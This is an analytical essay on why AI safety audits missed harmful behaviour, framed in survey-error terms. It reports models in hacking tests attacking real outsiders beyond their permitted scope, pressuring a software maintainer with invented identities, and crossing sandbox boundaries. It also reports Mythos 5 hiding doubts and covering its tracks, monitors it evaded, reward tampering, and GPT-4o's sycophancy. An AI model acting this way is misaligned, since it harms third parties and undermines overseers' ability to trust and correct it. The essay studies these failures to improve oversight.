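Anthropic had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within the permitted scope. This gap is most naturally described as a coverage error, though Anthropic doesn't use survey terms. The company has since built such a test, in which an auditing agent simulates the internet. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82 percent of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 percent and 33 percent of runs, respectively.

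Auditors would have needed very few runs of the right scenario. If Mythos 5 acts harmfully in 82 percent of those runs, the chance of seeing harmful behavior at least once in two independent runs is 97 percent (1 − 0.18²).

Anthropic warns that the 82 percent rate applies only to this test. The auditing agent tries to draw out bad behaviour, so a fixed environment would probably give lower rates. Nobody knows how often an impossible task and unclear permission occur together in real use. In every harmful run, the model had also stated that at least part of the situation was fake, which was true because it was a simulation. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient affects both sides of a comparison.

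Whether the gap is a coverage error depends on the target population. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack and safeguards are in place. If the audit was meant to cover only customers' use, the missing exercise may lie outside the population, in which case leaving it out would not be an error. But AI companies and their partners run hacking tests many thousands of times, often with safeguards off, and the incidents showed that these runs can harm outsiders. An audit meant to cover all uses of a model has to include these tests.

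The problem also appeared outside hacking exercises. In another new test, models received tasks in software engineering, data work and system administration that they could not complete without probing or crossing the boundary of their test environment. Mythos 5 attempted to cross it in 59 percent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 is the most likely to do this, but its chart shows a higher rate, 70 percent, for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap in the company's tests therefore existed before Mythos 5.

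### What the models said they believed

Anthropic's first account of the incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), contained a different kind of error. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had repeatedly written that the internet they could reach was simulated, and the company took this to be what they believed. It withdrew that conclusion in September after further experiments.

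In one experiment, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79 percent of the evidence to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence as real after only about 1 percent of its actions. The model could evidently tell when evidence was real, but its task affected how it interpreted the evidence.

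In another experiment, the researchers returned to the point just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it went ahead in roughly 45 percent of runs with or without the added signs. A plain statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from taking the original route, although in 22 percent of runs it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

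The July account recorded the models' statements correctly, but using them as a measure of belief was a mistake, known in survey research as specification error. It made the misalignment look milder than it was, because attacking a system sincerely believed to be fake is less alarming than attacking one that might be real. A similar error affected a monitor designed to catch sabotage and extreme recklessness. It flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50 percent when it could not.

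In July, Anthropic had also been somewhat reassured because the internal research model, its most recent, stopped its attack after recognising a real company. When the researchers re-ran the transcript from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. The July conclusion rested on a single run, which may have been lucky. But the re-runs covered only ten actions, so the model may usually have stopped later.

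### A search with its own frame

Anthropic's first search of a very large collection of transcripts missed one of the incidents. In July it reviewed 141,006 test runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. An AI agent had helped identify the relevant transcripts but overlooked a set from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered this in August while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluator. The overlooked set contained the fourth incident, from January.

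If the search's sampling frame was the list of 141,006 runs, the fourth incident had no chance of selection. Its omission was then a coverage error, and Anthropic needed a longer list. If the frame was every transcript Anthropic held, and the agent was a tool for screening them, the omission was a false negative, which is a measurement error, and Anthropic needed a more sensitive tool.

Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many tests unrelated to hacking and records from training. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 percent, for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others at least as severe.

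Finding all four again is a useful but weak check. A search that catches only 47 percent of incidents would find four out of four about 5 percent of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Anthropic also knew about these incidents when it designed the second search, so the search was probably more likely to find them than unknown ones. The first stage excluded any transcript without signs of internet access. The result is good evidence that few similar break-ins remain undiscovered, but much weaker evidence about misconduct that leaves no signs of internet access.

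The totals also can't be used to estimate how often models misbehave when they have the opportunity. The first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But most of the 141,006 runs may never have given the model both an open connection and a reason to look outside its target. The rate among runs that did could be thousands of times higher, and nobody has published the number of such runs.

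Routine monitoring should have caught the incidents earlier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had been extending its monitoring of its own coding agents but had neglected to monitor evaluations, especially those in environments built by others. For most of these, it ran automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts, some time after the tests. This allows selection error, because the reviews miss any incident outside the sample even though its transcript is on file. Anthropic found the January incident seven months after it happened.

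### The UK institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute discovered similar conduct while it was still happening. According to its *Incident Report*, security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July 2026. The institute had been running a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off their developers' safeguards, which was common practice in such tests. In ten runs, a model had acted against real people or organisations without permission.

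The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports the share for Mythos 5 as nine of 43 runs, or 21 percent. For a simple random sample of 43, the 95 percent interval would be about 11 to 35 percent. But the runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and instructions for others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used them. The nine runs therefore provide less evidence than nine independent cases would, and the true interval is wider.

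The audits before the model's release had not included this kind of exercise, so for them the incident is another coverage error. For the institute, it was a measurement error, because its own test did include the exercise and the misconduct was in the transcripts, but no monitor was checking during the runs whether models stayed within their task. The alarm came from general network security instead.

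UK AISI names several causes. Some prompts contained a mistake that made the exercise look impossible to solve within its scope, although Mythos 5 also misbehaved in runs without this mistake. Nobody had told the models not to target outsiders, because this hadn't seemed necessary with earlier models. The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access for those earlier models, and admits it didn't reconsider quickly enough as newer models became more capable.

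UK AISI warned in April that its audits for sabotage of safety research had "limited coverage of misaligned behaviours". After the July incident, it searched past transcripts for similar conduct and had scanned about 40,000 by early August, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

### Asking a model and watching it act

In October, Järviniemi and colleagues published the institute's follow-up. They edited a summary of Mythos 5's work up to its attack on the software project, adding more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about the situation.

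With about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples. Six of the seven models the researchers tested often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people.

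This matters for any audit that relies on questions. An auditor who described the situation to Mythos 5 and asked whether an attack would be acceptable would often have received the right answer, and could have concluded that the model would not attack. That would be a specification error, because the answer measures the model's judgement when asked, whereas the auditor wants to know what it does during a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they would need details of the training to test this.

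They also built 100 varied scenarios to test whether the incident was a one-off. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent. Four Claude models were in both this test and the one Anthropic built.

| Model | Any severely harmful action, Anthropic's test | Attempt to deliver harmful code, UK institute's test |
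|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |

The institute counted a narrower kind of action, so its rates should be lower, but that alone can't easily explain why the two tests differ by a factor of 1.4 for Mythos 5 and about 100 for Mythos 5.1. The scenarios and the auditing agents differed too. Although both organisations wrote their tests after the incidents with the same conduct in mind, an auditor who had only the institute's results would come close to clearing Mythos 5.1.

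Low rates in the institute's test have at least two other possible explanations. Newer Claude models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is real and how much comes from evaluation awareness. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver harmful code, but the main reason it gave for not completing an attack was practical obstacles. A more capable model with the same inclinations might get past those obstacles, and auditors would have had no warning of this from GPT-5.5's clean result.

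Adding the missing scenarios made later audits better at finding this conduct. UK AISI ran its new test on GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release, and *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked outsiders more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in 89 percent of runs Astra's reasoning included a statement that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might behave differently on a real network.

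### The flattering update to GPT-4o

An earlier failure involved ordinary conversations. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users and reinforced their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update had looked good in its tests and the small number of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. No test in the company's release process tracked sycophancy, and the company gave more weight to the positive results than to the testers' impressions.

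OpenAI says its tests were not broad or deep enough, and the tests it ran in-house may have had coverage error. But the live comparison drew on real conversations, which must have included many replies of the kind that users soon complained about. This comparison had specification error, because OpenAI recorded whether people liked the replies when it wanted to know whether the replies were good for them. A larger sample of users would only have made the misleading result more precise.

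The update had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training and testing therefore relied partly on the same kind of approval, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well in a test that measured it. The experts' doubts were valuable because they came from a different source. OpenAI had heard them before the release, so part of the failure was the decision to release the update, not the tests.

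### No goals beyond the task

None of these cases is known to involve a hidden objective. Anthropic found that the models in its four incidents were trying to solve the exercise they had been given, with no other goals, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. The UK incident involved more deception. When someone challenged Mythos 5 in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless, but UK AISI attributes this to the model's pursuit of the exercise. GPT-4o's flattery was visible to anyone who used it.

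Some evidence suggests that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't disclose. When Anthropic asked whether its actions might cause real harm, the model acknowledged the possibility in 13 percent of answers, but in 27 percent when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators would not read. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words also showed signs of "this is real" in 44 of the 234 actions where the model called the environment simulated in its reasoning. Anthropic treats this internal evidence as weak because such tools can produce false descriptions. Even if correct, it would suggest a concealed doubt about the situation rather than a concealed goal.

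The investigators found no other goals, but this is evidence only about the cases they examined. Anthropic has studied three of its four incidents in depth, and all of them came from hacking exercises in which a model worked on one narrow task for many hours. A model doing such a task has little occasion to reveal an unrelated objective.

Anthropic has shown that flawed training can produce an unintended goal. It trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 real training environments in which models could cheat. The resulting model was strongly motivated to get high scores and willing to tamper with its own reward. It carried out a simulated version of the attack on Hugging Face in 38 percent of runs, while none of the company's production models ever did. The researchers had deliberately concentrated the flaws, but the flaws were real. In a month-long review in the spring, Anthropic flagged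 more than 10 percent of the environments in its production training for problems that included cheating, broken tasks and faulty set-ups.

Neither Anthropic's assessments of these incidents nor the institute's reports document a hidden long-term objective in a released model. Both organisations arranged for METR to review their incidents independently. METR's agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. METR can therefore examine evidence that Anthropic's own search for break-ins was not designed to cover.
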